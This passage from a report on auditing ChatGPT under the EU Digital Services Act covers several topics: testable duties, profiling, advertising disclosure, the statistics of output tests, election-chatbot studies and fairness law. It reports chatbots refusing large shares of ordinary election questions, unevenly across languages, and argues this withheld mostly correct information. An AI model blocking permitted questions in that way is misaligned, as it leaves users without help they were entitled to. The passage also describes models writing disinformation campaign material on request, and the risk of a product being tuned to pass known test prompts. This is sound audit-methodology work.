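The Delegated Regulation clearly allows the last two methods. Its Recital 17, quoted in *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks", including checks of algorithmic systems. Under Recital 92 of the Act, auditors may also use outside studies, such as those by vetted researchers.

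Comparing the logs with the output test can reveal what neither shows alone. The logs might show a search for 97% of voting questions while the output test finds one for only 70%. The gap could arise because ChatGPT seldom searches when the question is in Maltese, a language few real users write in but a third of the test prompts used.

### Duties and tests

In the table, "disputed criterion" means that the auditor can collect the evidence, but people disagree about what counts as compliance or whether the duty applies.

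| Duty | Binds a search engine? | Most useful evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and conditions (Article 14) | Yes | The published terms, compared with a sample of blocked prompts and suspended accounts | Testable now |
| Reporting of illegal content (Article 16) | Only if it is also a host | Trial reports, with the time and content of each reply | Testable with a disputed criterion |
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Yes | Supporting documents, the provider's evaluations, incident records, output tests | Testable with a disputed criterion |
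| Mitigation (Article 35) | Yes | Experiments with and without the measure, logs from before and after | Testable with a disputed criterion |
| Option without profiling (Article 38) | Yes | The full text that the model receives, experiments with contrasting users | Testable with a disputed criterion |
| Advertising repository (Article 39) | Yes | Advertising logs, compared with the repository | Testable now, but the criterion for context hints is disputed |
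| Data access (Article 40) | Yes | Requests and replies, the data supplied, accounts from researchers and regulators | Not testable by an auditor alone |
| Compliance function (Article 41) | Yes | Minutes, reporting lines, interviews | Testable now |
| Transparency reports (Articles 15 and 42) | Yes | Figures recalculated from logs, a second review of sampled moderation decisions | Testable now |

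"Testable now" applies to the core of a duty, not to every word of it. An auditor can easily check whether OpenAI publishes its terms in the official languages of every member state where it offers ChatGPT. Article 14 also requires the company to enforce those terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", which is harder to judge. An auditor can check in minutes of meetings whether the head of compliance reports directly to top management, but whether that person has "sufficient authority" is partly a matter of opinion.

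The first transparency report is due within two months of the duties starting, around the beginning of March 2027. It must give indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate for automated moderation. An auditor can check this rate by having people review a random sample of the moderation decisions. Only platforms have to break the figures down by language and state how many moderators work in each one. OpenAI could therefore publish one error rate for the whole EU, and a filter that worked badly in Hungarian might not show up in it. The auditor would have to raise the problem under Article 34, which requires providers to consider linguistic aspects.

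For data access, the auditor can check whether OpenAI met its deadlines. The researchers who used the data are better placed to judge whether they were complete and usable. If no researchers apply for access in 2027, there will be little to audit.

### An option without profiling

Article 38 requires a designated service that uses recommender systems to offer at least one option "not based on profiling" for each system. On a social network, this could be a chronological feed, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

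It is unclear which part of a chatbot is the recommender system, but the Act's definition seems broad enough to cover both the search step and the written answer. It covers software that suggests or prioritises information, including after a search, or otherwise determines its "relative order or prominence". The algorithm that selects which pages to fetch and cite when ChatGPT searches fits this definition well. The answer is harder to classify because, as Olaizola Rosenblat points out, the user gets a synthesis instead of a ranked list, so it is less obvious what the system prioritised. Still, an answer that recommends one pharmacy in its first sentence and mentions another in passing gives them different prominence.

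The harder question is what counts as profiling. Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines it as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, interests or behaviour. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory across conversations should count. On her view, letting users switch memory off and open a temporary chat could satisfy Article 38 of the DSA if users did not also reveal personal information within a single conversation. After half an hour, a user may have disclosed their occupation, illnesses and political leanings, all of which can shape the next answer.

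There is a good argument for excluding the current conversation from the definition of profiling. A user who says she has diabetes and asks for breakfast ideas wants the model to use that information. Someone who searches for "breakfast for diabetics" gives a search engine the same information, and few people would call the results profiling.

But suppose she then asks about travel insurance, and the software picks sources for people with chronic illnesses, or it guesses from her wording that she is elderly and simplifies the answer. Based only on the wording of the GDPR's definition, either case looks like profiling, because the definition includes predictions about a person and does not require the company to store them after the conversation ends.

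A strict reading of Article 38 would be less disruptive than it sounds, because the article requires only one option that ignores all earlier messages and does not make it the default. That option could not make sense of "and what about the other one?", but OpenAI could offer it as a mode that treats each message as a new query, as search engines did for decades. A more convenient compromise would let the option use earlier messages to understand the current question, but not to infer the user's characteristics or tailor answers on unrelated subjects. Article 38 does not mention this compromise, and Olaizola Rosenblat thinks providers need further guidance.

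Solarova and colleagues observe that on social media, auditors can confirm that an option without profiling exists, but not whether it ends the profiling or only gives the system less data. A chatbot's memory setting is easier to test because the memory typically reaches the model as text. With full access, the auditor can switch on the option without profiling and read everything the software sends to the model and to the search index. If that text still includes a note about the user's politics, for example, the option fails. If it includes no such note, the auditor still has to check whether the index uses the account's history in some other way.

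The auditor can do so with test accounts, some with a history of conservative questions and others with a history of left-wing ones. All the accounts would ask the same questions with the option switched on, and the auditor would compare the cited sources. The auditor would need several accounts with identical histories, because their answers will differ by chance. Only a difference between the two groups larger than this chance variation points to profiling.

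An auditor can run a similar experiment within a conversation. In half the conversations, the user could first mention being a nurse with back pain, and in all of them the user would then ask for news about pension reform. This would measure how much the remark changes the choice of sources, but not whether the change counts as profiling, which is a legal question. The auditor should publish the size of the effect either way. EY reported only that YouTube's options "influence" the recommendations, which could describe a large effect or a negligible one.

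Recital 94 calls for the setting to be directly accessible where the recommendations appear, so a switch deep in a privacy menu might not be enough.

### Context hints in the advertising repository

Article 39 requires a designated service to maintain a public, searchable repository of all the advertisements it shows, and to keep each one there until a year after it last appeared. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. According to Olaizola Rosenblat, they appear as "sponsored" cards under the answers for users on the free plan or the cheap Go subscription, and OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their products may be relevant.

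The repository must state whether the advertiser intended an advertisement specifically for "one or more particular groups of recipients" and, if so, the main parameters used to reach them or exclude others. It is disputed whether a context hint is such a parameter. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints for each advertisement, because they would show whether a company can ask for its advertisement to appear next to a conversation in which someone describes symptoms. She expects OpenAI may contest this.

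OpenAI can reasonably argue that a hint selects conversations, not people. The same user may see an advertisement for hiking boots while planning a holiday but not an hour later while asking about taxes. Newspapers have long placed car advertisements beside car reviews without claiming to target a group of readers.

The argument weakens as the hints become more personal. An advertiser that writes the hint "the user has just lost her job" plainly wants to reach unemployed people, who are a group of recipients in any ordinary sense, even if it identifies them by what they are typing rather than by a stored profile. Recital 95 also provides that the repository should include "targeting criteria and delivery criteria", particularly for people in vulnerable situations. A hint that determines where an advertisement appears is a delivery criterion, though Article 39 itself does not use those words.

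So the text probably requires disclosure of hints that describe a person's situation, but may not require it for topics such as "hiking". Somebody would have to separate the personal hints from the topics, and an advertiser could disguise a personal hint as a topic, for instance by writing "redundancy payments". Publishing all the hints would be simpler and would let outsiders judge which ones are personal.

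OpenAI might also call the hints trade secrets. In a paper on Article 39, Grisse examines whether targeting parameters can still be secret if other articles, such as 26 and 27, already make providers disclose them. OpenAI may have a stronger claim to secrecy than a platform would, because those two articles bind only platforms. As a search engine, ChatGPT may never have had to show users the parameters. But Article 39 contains no exception for trade secrets, while the rules on researchers' data access and published audit reports both mention confidential information.

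The rest of Article 39 is easy to test. The auditor can draw a random sample of advertisements from the internal logs and check that the repository lists each one with the right payer, dates and number of people reached. It can also place a few advertisements of its own, with known hints, and see what the public entries contain. These checks are worthwhile because the Commission has already found such faults elsewhere. According to EUbusiness' *TikTok ads system breaking EU online content rules*, the Commission objected that TikTok's repository lacked necessary information about the content of advertisements, the users targeted and who had paid, and that the public could not search it comprehensively.

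### Combining the methods

For Articles 34 and 35, an auditor needs to combine several kinds of evidence, and researchers have proposed different ways to do this. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend drawing a sample suited to each risk and having people analyse the legal status of its contents, so that the quantitative and legal findings support each other. They distinguish samples taken before moderation, which show what users upload, from samples taken afterwards, which show what other users see.

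For a chatbot, the earlier sample would contain prompts and draft answers before filtering, and the later one would contain the answers users see. Comparing the two would show how much harm the filters stop and how many good answers they block. The auditor would have to justify the sample size, and a simple random sample is nearly useless for studying rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 involves suicidal thoughts, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one. The auditor would have to search for such conversations, and would miss any that the search method doesn't find. Logs also cover only the model that was running at the time. After an update, the auditor could send the old prompts to the new model, but in a long conversation users would have replied differently to the new model's answers.

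Risk-scenario-based auditing starts with a description of how harm could occur. Solarova and colleagues divide it into four steps: planning, defining scenarios, developing measurements and evaluating. In one scenario, Portuguese citizens in Belgium might ask about postal voting in the last month before an election and get the Belgian deadline. An auditor could then measure, for example, the share of wrong deadlines and the share of answers given without a search. Writing a scenario also requires the kind of detail that the Commission found lacking in TikTok's assessment. Solarova and colleagues object that in practice the approach still relies on code reviews, documents and interface checks. That is a fair criticism of how people have used it, but auditors can just as well test a scenario with an experiment. The more lasting problem is that an auditor who works only from scenarios will miss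 harms that nobody imagined.

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three layers. A governance audit examines the company's procedures and lines of responsibility. A model audit examines what the model can and cannot do after its initial training, before anyone builds it into a product. An application audit examines a finished product, including its effects over time. The results of each audit feed into the others. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends the scheme to other generative systems and argues that auditing the application alone is not enough, because some risks, such as those from the choice of training data, are easier to deal with earlier in development.

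The scheme does not settle who should carry out the audits or what should happen afterwards, both of which the Digital Services Act regulates. It does draw attention to the model layer, which the Act hardly mentions. Auditors in the first rounds worked mostly on governance, and an audit of ChatGPT's live answers would belong to the application layer. The model sits between these two layers and comes under the Act only as part of the service or as a related system. Much of the evidence about the model will come from OpenAI's own evaluations before release. The scheme gives more guidance on what to examine than on how to measure it.

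The three proposals suit different stages of the same audit. For the voters in Belgium, the auditor would use the scenario to decide what to look for, and a sample from the logs to estimate how often such questions occur and how often the answer is wrong. The auditor could then trace the errors through the layers, and might find that nobody at OpenAI was responsible for elections in small language groups, that the model often confuses the two countries, or that an edit to the hidden instructions in April stopped it from searching.

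The timing of audits is harder to reconcile. Mökander and colleagues want application audits to be continuous, but the Act requires an audit once a year, and OpenAI can change ChatGPT at any time. The auditor could leave its test prompts with the company and ask it to run them after every update. But the company could then adjust the product to pass those prompts, so the auditor would have to keep some of them secret.

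## Testing what a chatbot says: prompts, repetition and error

Most claims in a risk assessment are about how often a chatbot does something, so an auditor has to test them by estimating a rate from a sample of answers. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but earlier choices can change the result completely.

### The steps of an output test

Suppose OpenAI wrote in its risk assessment that ChatGPT rarely misinforms people about voting. An auditor could test this as follows.

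1. State the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "Rarely misinforms" might become "gives a wrong registration deadline in at most 2% of answers".
2. Define the population of questions, for example all questions about registration deadlines that users in the EU ask in the three months before an election.
3. Draw a sample of prompts from that population, ideally at random from the provider's logs.
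4. Fix the conditions that could change the answer, including the language, location, type of account, memory setting, product version and date.
5. Send each prompt several times, each time in a new conversation.
6. Label the answers by rules written in advance. The rules have to settle, for instance, whether a refusal counts as an error, and whether the right day with the wrong year does.
7. Calculate the error rate and the range of rates compatible with it.
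8. Compare that range with the threshold from the first step.

The third step is usually the weakest. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish random samples from convenience samples, which contain whatever was easiest to collect. Outsiders rarely have the chatbot's logs, so they mostly write the prompts themselves. Their results therefore apply only to the questions they thought voters would ask.

Repetition matters because a chatbot's answers vary randomly. If it gets a particular deadline wrong in one run out of ten, a single run will miss the error 90% of the time. Ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

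The auditor has to set the threshold before seeing the result, because afterwards it is always possible to choose one that the product passes. If 12 of 1,000 independent answers give a wrong deadline, the observed error rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 2.1%. An interval calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. The auditor therefore cannot quite rule out a rate above 2%, and should either report that or collect more answers. A paired-prompt test follows the same steps but estimates the difference between two rates.

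### The app and the developer interface

Many researchers send their prompts through the developer interface, or API, which lets other companies' software use the model directly. This method is quick, and the tester can set the temperature and often choose a version of the model from a particular date. But most people use ChatGPT through an app or a website, where hidden instructions, filters, memory and search can change the answer.

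In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each, through both the consumer products and the developer interface. The prompts came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery. The consumer products scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. They were also less consistent: two runs of the same question agreed on right or wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the developer interface.

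Some individual gaps were far larger. On a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the consumer product than through the developer interface. On a test of social bias, it did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the developer interface but worse in the consumer product, so testing through the developer interface ranked the consumer versions in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues then tried to imitate the consumer products by adding publicly circulated copies of the products' hidden instructions. This made the answers about as inconsistent as the consumer ones, but the average gap in accuracy, regardless of direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature did not help either. The researchers could not identify the cause of the gap because they could not confirm that both routes led to the same model. They also switched off web search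 where they could, so the gap might be quite different for a question about next month's election.

Scores from the consumer product can be higher or lower than those from the developer interface, so a tester cannot apply one fixed correction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how far chatbots go along with pseudo-science, scored Gemini 2.0 Flash 27 points lower on the web than through the developer interface, but Gemini 3 Pro 21 points higher. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that ChatGPT's app failed safety tests less often than its developer interface, but the app mostly ran a different model, so the comparison cannot show whether the app's safeguards caused the difference. Some features exist only in the consumer product. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) mentions ChatGPT's health feature, which turns on automatically when it detects a personal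 health question and can draw on medical records that the user has connected.

A test through the developer interface is decent evidence about the model. But to support a claim about ChatGPT as a service, the auditor has to test the consumer product, or at least repeat a good part of the sample there.

### Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT in 2024

The best-known election test of this kind in the EU is more than two years old, and the products have changed a great deal since. AI Forensics had found factual errors in 30% of Copilot's answers to simple election questions and shown that chatbots would suggest disinformation as a campaign strategy. Microsoft and Google responded by blocking many election questions. In *Chatbots*, a report for AI Forensics, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested how consistently the blocks worked.

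The researchers wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, 50 about the June 2024 European Parliament election and 50 about the US presidential election. They translated the questions into nine more languages with Google Translate and had native speakers check the results. On 17 and 18 July 2024, a program sent each version to Copilot twice from Dutch internet addresses, for a total of 2,000 queries. Refusals were easy to label because Copilot used the same stock sentence for all of them.

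Copilot refused about half of the queries on the EU election, but the rate depended heavily on the language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports refusal rates of 93% in English (90% in the original report) and 23% in Greek. In German, the language with the most native speakers in the EU, Copilot refused only 28% of queries.

The researchers tested Gemini and ChatGPT separately by hand, asking 20 of the questions once in each of five languages. Gemini answered 2 of the 100 prompts, both requests in German for the latest election news, with mostly irrelevant YouTube Music links. ChatGPT had no comparable block. It wrongly said that no member state makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do.

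Romano and colleagues also used the developer interfaces of Google and OpenAI to send eleven models ten prompts asking for campaign material. None of the 110 answers was a refusal, although Gemini's consumer version had refused all ten prompts a few months earlier. Anyone who tested Gemini only through the developer interface would have concluded that Google had no election safeguard.

Three months after the main test, Stanusch and colleagues repeated the 50 EU questions on Copilot in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. The refusal rate was now about 30% in all four languages. Dutch and Romanian had been below 30% in July, so the gap between languages narrowed mainly because Copilot refused fewer questions in English and Polish. The retest was manual while the first test was automated, which could explain part of the change, but probably not a fall from around 90% to 30%. Microsoft may have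 relaxed the block after the European election. The researchers discovered the change by chance.

In roughly the same period, AlgorithmWatch saw Copilot's refusals increase. Its study, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, covers three German state elections in September 2024. Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions in August and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch had reported its findings to Microsoft. Even then, the rate varied by topic, from about 80% for questions on election procedures to as little as 2% for some questions about parties or candidates. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they covered different elections. Whether Copilot refused election questions depended on the month, the language, the election and the topic.

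### How much 93 refusals in 100 queries can prove

Copilot received 100 queries in English about the EU election and refused 93. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of independent observations, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.93 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from 86% to 97%.

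But the 100 queries were 50 questions asked twice, and the second run of a question may add very little. The total of 93 refusals doesn't show how much it added. At one extreme, Copilot could have refused 46 questions both times, one question once, and three questions never, so the second run would have been almost a copy of the first. At the other extreme, it could have refused 43 questions both times and the other seven once each. The refusals would then look like chance, and the second run would have been nearly as informative as 50 new questions.

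Statisticians express this with the correlation ρ between runs of the same question. If a test asks *k* questions *m* times each, the effective number of observations is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At the first extreme, ρ is about 0.85, so the 100 queries are worth about 54 independent ones and the interval widens to between 83% and 97%. Running each question ten times would hardly narrow it, because those 500 queries would be worth only about 58 independent ones. The researchers would have needed more questions to learn more about the ones voters ask. More runs would help if the claim concerned only these 50 questions.

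Wang and colleagues deal with this by sampling questions rather than individual runs when they compare consistency. They draw questions at random from their list, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result. They do this 10,000 times to see how much the result varies.

The main finding on Copilot holds under the stricter count. Even if the Greek queries count as only 50 observations, the interval for 23% runs from about 14% to 36%, far from the English interval. The 2% for Gemini is less certain. Both answers came from the same German request, once about the EU and once about the US, so they may well reflect a single gap in the block. None of these intervals accounts for possible differences between the researchers' questions and those of real voters.

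### Whether a refusal is a success

AI Forensics counted a refusal as a sign that the safeguard worked. Stanusch and colleagues defend this by arguing that chatbots make false statements without any fact-checking, so blocking answers on critical topics is better than giving them unless the provider has another effective safeguard. Counting refusals this way is clearly right when the prompt asks for a campaign to discourage people from voting.

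For ordinary questions the argument is much weaker. According to AlgorithmWatch, about 5–10% of the answers Copilot did give contained clear factual errors. If the blocked questions were similar, blocking 100 of them prevented 5 to 10 wrong answers and withheld 90 to 95 with no clear error. At the earlier error rate of 30%, it would have prevented 30 wrong answers and withheld 70 others. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are and where users go next. Copilot's stock message sent them to Bing's search results, not to an electoral authority.

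We therefore can't tell from the refusal rates whether Greek or English speakers were worse off. Greek speakers got more answers and more information than English speakers, but also more errors. To compare the two groups, the researchers would have had to check the answers as well as count the refusals.

*HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical answers in nine languages, counts a refusal as a failure because it leaves the user without help. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall, but 2% of those in Zulu.

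A better test of voting questions would use at least four labels for answers: correct and complete, correct but incomplete, wrong, or a refusal. It would also record whether each answer sends the user to an official source. A test that counted only refusals would record no safeguard when a provider lets the model answer but supplies it with election information. In the United States, for example, ChatGPT now draws on registration deadlines and polling places that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

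### Audits of 2025 and 2026

Later audits mostly check whether the answers are correct, and their results differ greatly. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) and de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) both examined questions from American voters. A fourth study, by Forum AI, covered news topics including elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

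| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU (2025) | News, in 14 languages | At least one significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| States United, early 2026 | Voting in three US states | A checkable fact that was wrong | 0% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting in ten US states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |

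Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Of the 29% that de la Fuente and colleagues found, more than half were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. About 12% of all answers were outdated or wrong, including two in which Meta's chatbot gave the wrong date for Election Day. The choice of states also affects the figures, because the researchers deliberately picked several that had recently changed their rules. They queried five of the six models through the developer interface, so the figures may not match what voters see in the apps.

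The 0% needs even more careful interpretation. Accuracy probably did improve, since States United had found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in its first round, in autumn 2025. But the two rounds used different sets of questions and states. During the second round, Google also began to replace its written summaries with bare lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, but States United did not count these omissions as errors. It warns that the 0% does not mean the answers were complete or that the result would hold for other questions.

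Small differences between products may be due to chance. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of the English answers from GPT-5.5 as accurate and complete, and 84% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is a difference of eight answers out of 150, and they ran each prompt only once. They describe such differences as indicative.

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the same people repeat the same kind of test. According to the EBU, 51% of answers to the BBC's questions had significant issues in an earlier BBC study, and this fell to 37% in the EBU study.

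### No failures in 3,000 answers

A chatbot can pass every test in an audit and still sometimes fail. If it fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent answers is (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 answers, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so an auditor who sees no failure can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after a test with no failures is about 3 divided by the number of answers.

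If each of the 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function asked one such question a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 159,000 bad answers a month. The true number could be zero, since the test gives only an upper limit on the rate.

In *HealMed*, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of 3,600 medical questions, which puts the upper limit on its refusal rate at about 0.08% if the answers were independent. The answers were in nine languages, with about 400 in each, so the limit for any one language is about 0.75%. The limit is also about 0.75% for States United's 402 responses, but those came from only about 33 different questions. If repeated runs of a question added no information, the limit for voters' questions in general would be nearly 9%.

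For the most serious harms, even a 0.1% failure rate is far too high. To show that a chatbot encourages suicide in fewer than one conversation in a million, an auditor would need about three million independent conversations without a failure. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, three million queries would take almost seven years.

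A more practical approach is to test the dangerous conversations separately. Suppose the provider's logs show that one conversation in 1,000 involves suicidal thoughts, and the auditor finds no failure in 3,000 independent test conversations of this kind. The failure rate in such conversations is then below 0.1%, so these failures occur in fewer than one in a million of all conversations. This works only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the estimate from the logs is accurate.

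### People and models as labellers

All these calculations assume that the labels are right. For the questions from voters, de la Fuente and colleagues first wrote reference answers from official sources. A language model compared each chatbot answer with the reference and listed possible faults, and a team of seven analysts then assigned the labels. Without a reference answer, a labelling model may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. For example, if both learned last year's deadline in training, the labeller will mark a wrong answer as correct.

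Researchers usually check labels by having two people, or a person and a model, label the same answers independently. The simplest measure is the share on which they agree, but it can flatter them. Suppose two labellers each mark 90% of the answers as correct and 10% as wrong. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

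κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two labellers agree on 92% of the answers and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, so 92% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, since both labellers can misread a rule in the same way.

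The number of labels checked also matters. De la Fuente and colleagues used a language model to label another 600 answers to prompts containing misleading claims about elections. Analysts reviewed 5% of them, or 30 answers, and judged the model to be 92% to 100% accurate. But even 30 correct labels out of 30 would be compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 items and agreed with the automatic labels on 98.7%, though their questions were mostly multiple-choice or numerical, which are easier to mark.

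When failures are rare, a good labelling model can still produce a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the model catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 2.9% of all answers (0.9% correctly and 1.98% wrongly). The reported rate is nearly three times the true one, and about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. Having people review every flagged answer would remove the false alarms. They would also need to review a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many harmful ones the model missed.

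In *Can't LLMs do that?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explored how far auditors under the Digital Services Act could rely on large language models. In February 2025 they brought together twelve experts in law, social science and computing at TU Delft in the Netherlands. Three teams discussed the legal, social and technical problems, then tried prompts for labelling platform content with several models.

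The experts concluded that models could help auditors label far more material, but people must review the output. They recommended testing each labelling prompt repeatedly with different wordings, setting the temperature to zero, and requiring the model to explain each label. They preferred models that anyone can download, because an auditor can repeat the work later with the same version. Legal definitions helped the models, but rare or complicated legal terms could confuse them. The teams also got more precise labels when they gave a model only a few categories at a time. For an answer about voting, an auditor could therefore ask separately whether the date is right, whether the cited page supports it, and whether an important exception is missing.

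This advice is sensible, but it comes from a discussion and small trials, not from a measurement of how often the models were right. The workshop also dealt with platform content, such as political advertisements, rather than chatbot answers. A model's explanation can help a reviewer spot a mistake, but a wrong label may still come with a plausible explanation. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues suggest that future studies measure how well people and models agree when they label together. Until such results exist for chatbot answers, an auditor who uses a model to label ChatGPT's output would have to measure this agreement separately for each type of harm and each language.

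## Fairness and inclusion claims: from a promise to a measurable test

An auditor can check a chatbot's answer about a voting deadline against an official source, but no such source exists for fair career advice. Before anyone can test whether a chatbot is fair, someone has to decide which groups to compare and what to measure. Companies mostly don't specify either in their public statements.

### Promises by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

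One of the more precise claims comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), which reports "no difference in overall response quality" between users whose names suggest different genders, races or ethnicities. An auditor can test this claim because it could turn out to be false. But it leaves out how small a difference the study could have detected, and quality is only one thing that users might mean by fairness. The same study found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases. Both results can be true because a well-written response can still contain a stereotype, such as a story in which every nurse is a woman.

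In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote of Gemini's image feature that "we want it to work well for everyone". This states an aim of inclusion but no standard of comparison. If Google improved the feature a lot for English speakers and slightly for Estonian speakers, it would work better for everyone, but the gap between the two groups would widen.

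Microsoft's *Principles and approach* states the principle that "AI systems should treat all people fairly". Its principle of inclusiveness, stated in *Empowering responsible AI practices*, is that they "should empower everyone and engage people". No test could show either statement to be false, because both describe how systems ought to be.

Two of the company's other pages are more specific. Microsoft's *What is responsible AI?* divides fairness into quality of service, availability of resources and less stereotyping. *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* adds that systems should avoid affecting "similarly situated groups of people in different ways". Someone still has to decide which groups are similarly situated. A Maltese speaker and a German speaker who ask the same medical question have the same need, but the model was trained on far less Maltese text.

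### What EU law means by discrimination

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, political opinion, disability, age or sexual orientation. The words "such as" leave the list open. Lawyers disagree about how far the Charter binds private companies, as Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Discrimination*.

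The more detailed rules are in EU directives, which member states turn into national law. The directives protect a closed list of six grounds: gender, age, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. All six apply at work. For goods and services, EU law covers only gender and ethnicity, although some member states have gone further. Language and political opinion, which matter a great deal for a chatbot, are in the Charter but not in the directives.

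The directives prohibit three kinds of conduct:

- Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. A recruiter's chatbot might reject Fatima and invite Julia although their CVs are identical.
- Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A filter that blocked messages with many spelling mistakes could shut out people with dyslexia. The rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.
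- Harassment means unwanted conduct related to a protected ground that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile, degrading or offensive environment.

A company can discriminate without intending to or even noticing. It is less clear whether discrimination law covers a model's developer or only the firm that uses it. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that it may cover developers too. The question hardly matters for ChatGPT, because OpenAI both developed the model and uses it.

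### Insults and lopsided patterns

Hacker and colleagues divide discriminatory output into two broad categories. The first is demeaning or abusive content, which can do harm in a single answer. For example, the German model Luminous completed the words "Muslims are" with "the enemies of humanity". The second is inadequate representation, which is visible only across many answers. Nothing is wrong with one story about a male chief executive, but if 97 of a hundred requests for a story about a chief executive produce a man, the pattern may be a problem.

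Existing discrimination law is hard to apply to either category. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an employer who publicly says they won't hire immigrants or gay people can be committing direct discrimination, even if no vacancy is open. But the statement must have a real link to an employer's hiring policy. A chatbot's statement to a user that nobody should hire gay people usually has no such link.

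Hacker and colleagues think such a remark is better treated as harassment. They argue that courts should presume the chatbot makes similar remarks to other users unless the company proves the answer was an outlier. An output test suits this question well, since the provider could run the same prompt a few thousand times and count similar remarks. In 2009 Germany's highest labour court held that xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet was not harassment, partly because it covered so little of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues reply that a chatbot's whole service is language. Their argument seems sound for ethnicity, but for sexual orientation and religion it depends on national law, because the directives protect those grounds only at work.

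Under-representation generally counts as neither discrimination nor harassment, because nobody loses a job or a loan through a story about a male executive.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Digital Services Act protects people only where national law already recognises the harm. They are right about the removal of illegal content, but their conclusion seems too narrow for Article 34, which covers negative effects on dignity and non-discrimination even when the output is lawful. The dispute about whether the Charter binds companies is also largely irrelevant here, because the Act itself obliges the provider to assess these effects. OpenAI's risk assessment should therefore cover demeaning answers, even if no court would call them harassment.

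The case for including under-representation is weaker. OpenAI could reply that a hundred stories about male executives do not stop any woman from exercising a right, and Hacker and colleagues concede that a link to hiring decisions would be hard to prove. But Article 34 covers "foreseeable" effects, and the link is much closer when an answer could influence someone's choice. If ChatGPT suggested engineering to boys and nursing to girls with the same school marks, few people would doubt that this could affect equal access to work. A reasonable auditor would expect measurements for such tasks first and worry less about stories.

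### Five ways to measure fairness and inclusion

| Measure | What the auditor compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment in paired prompts | Answers to two prompts that differ in one feature | The same request for salary advice from Fatima and Julia |
| Equal error or refusal rates | The share of wrong or refused answers for each group | Wrong answers to pension questions from men and women |
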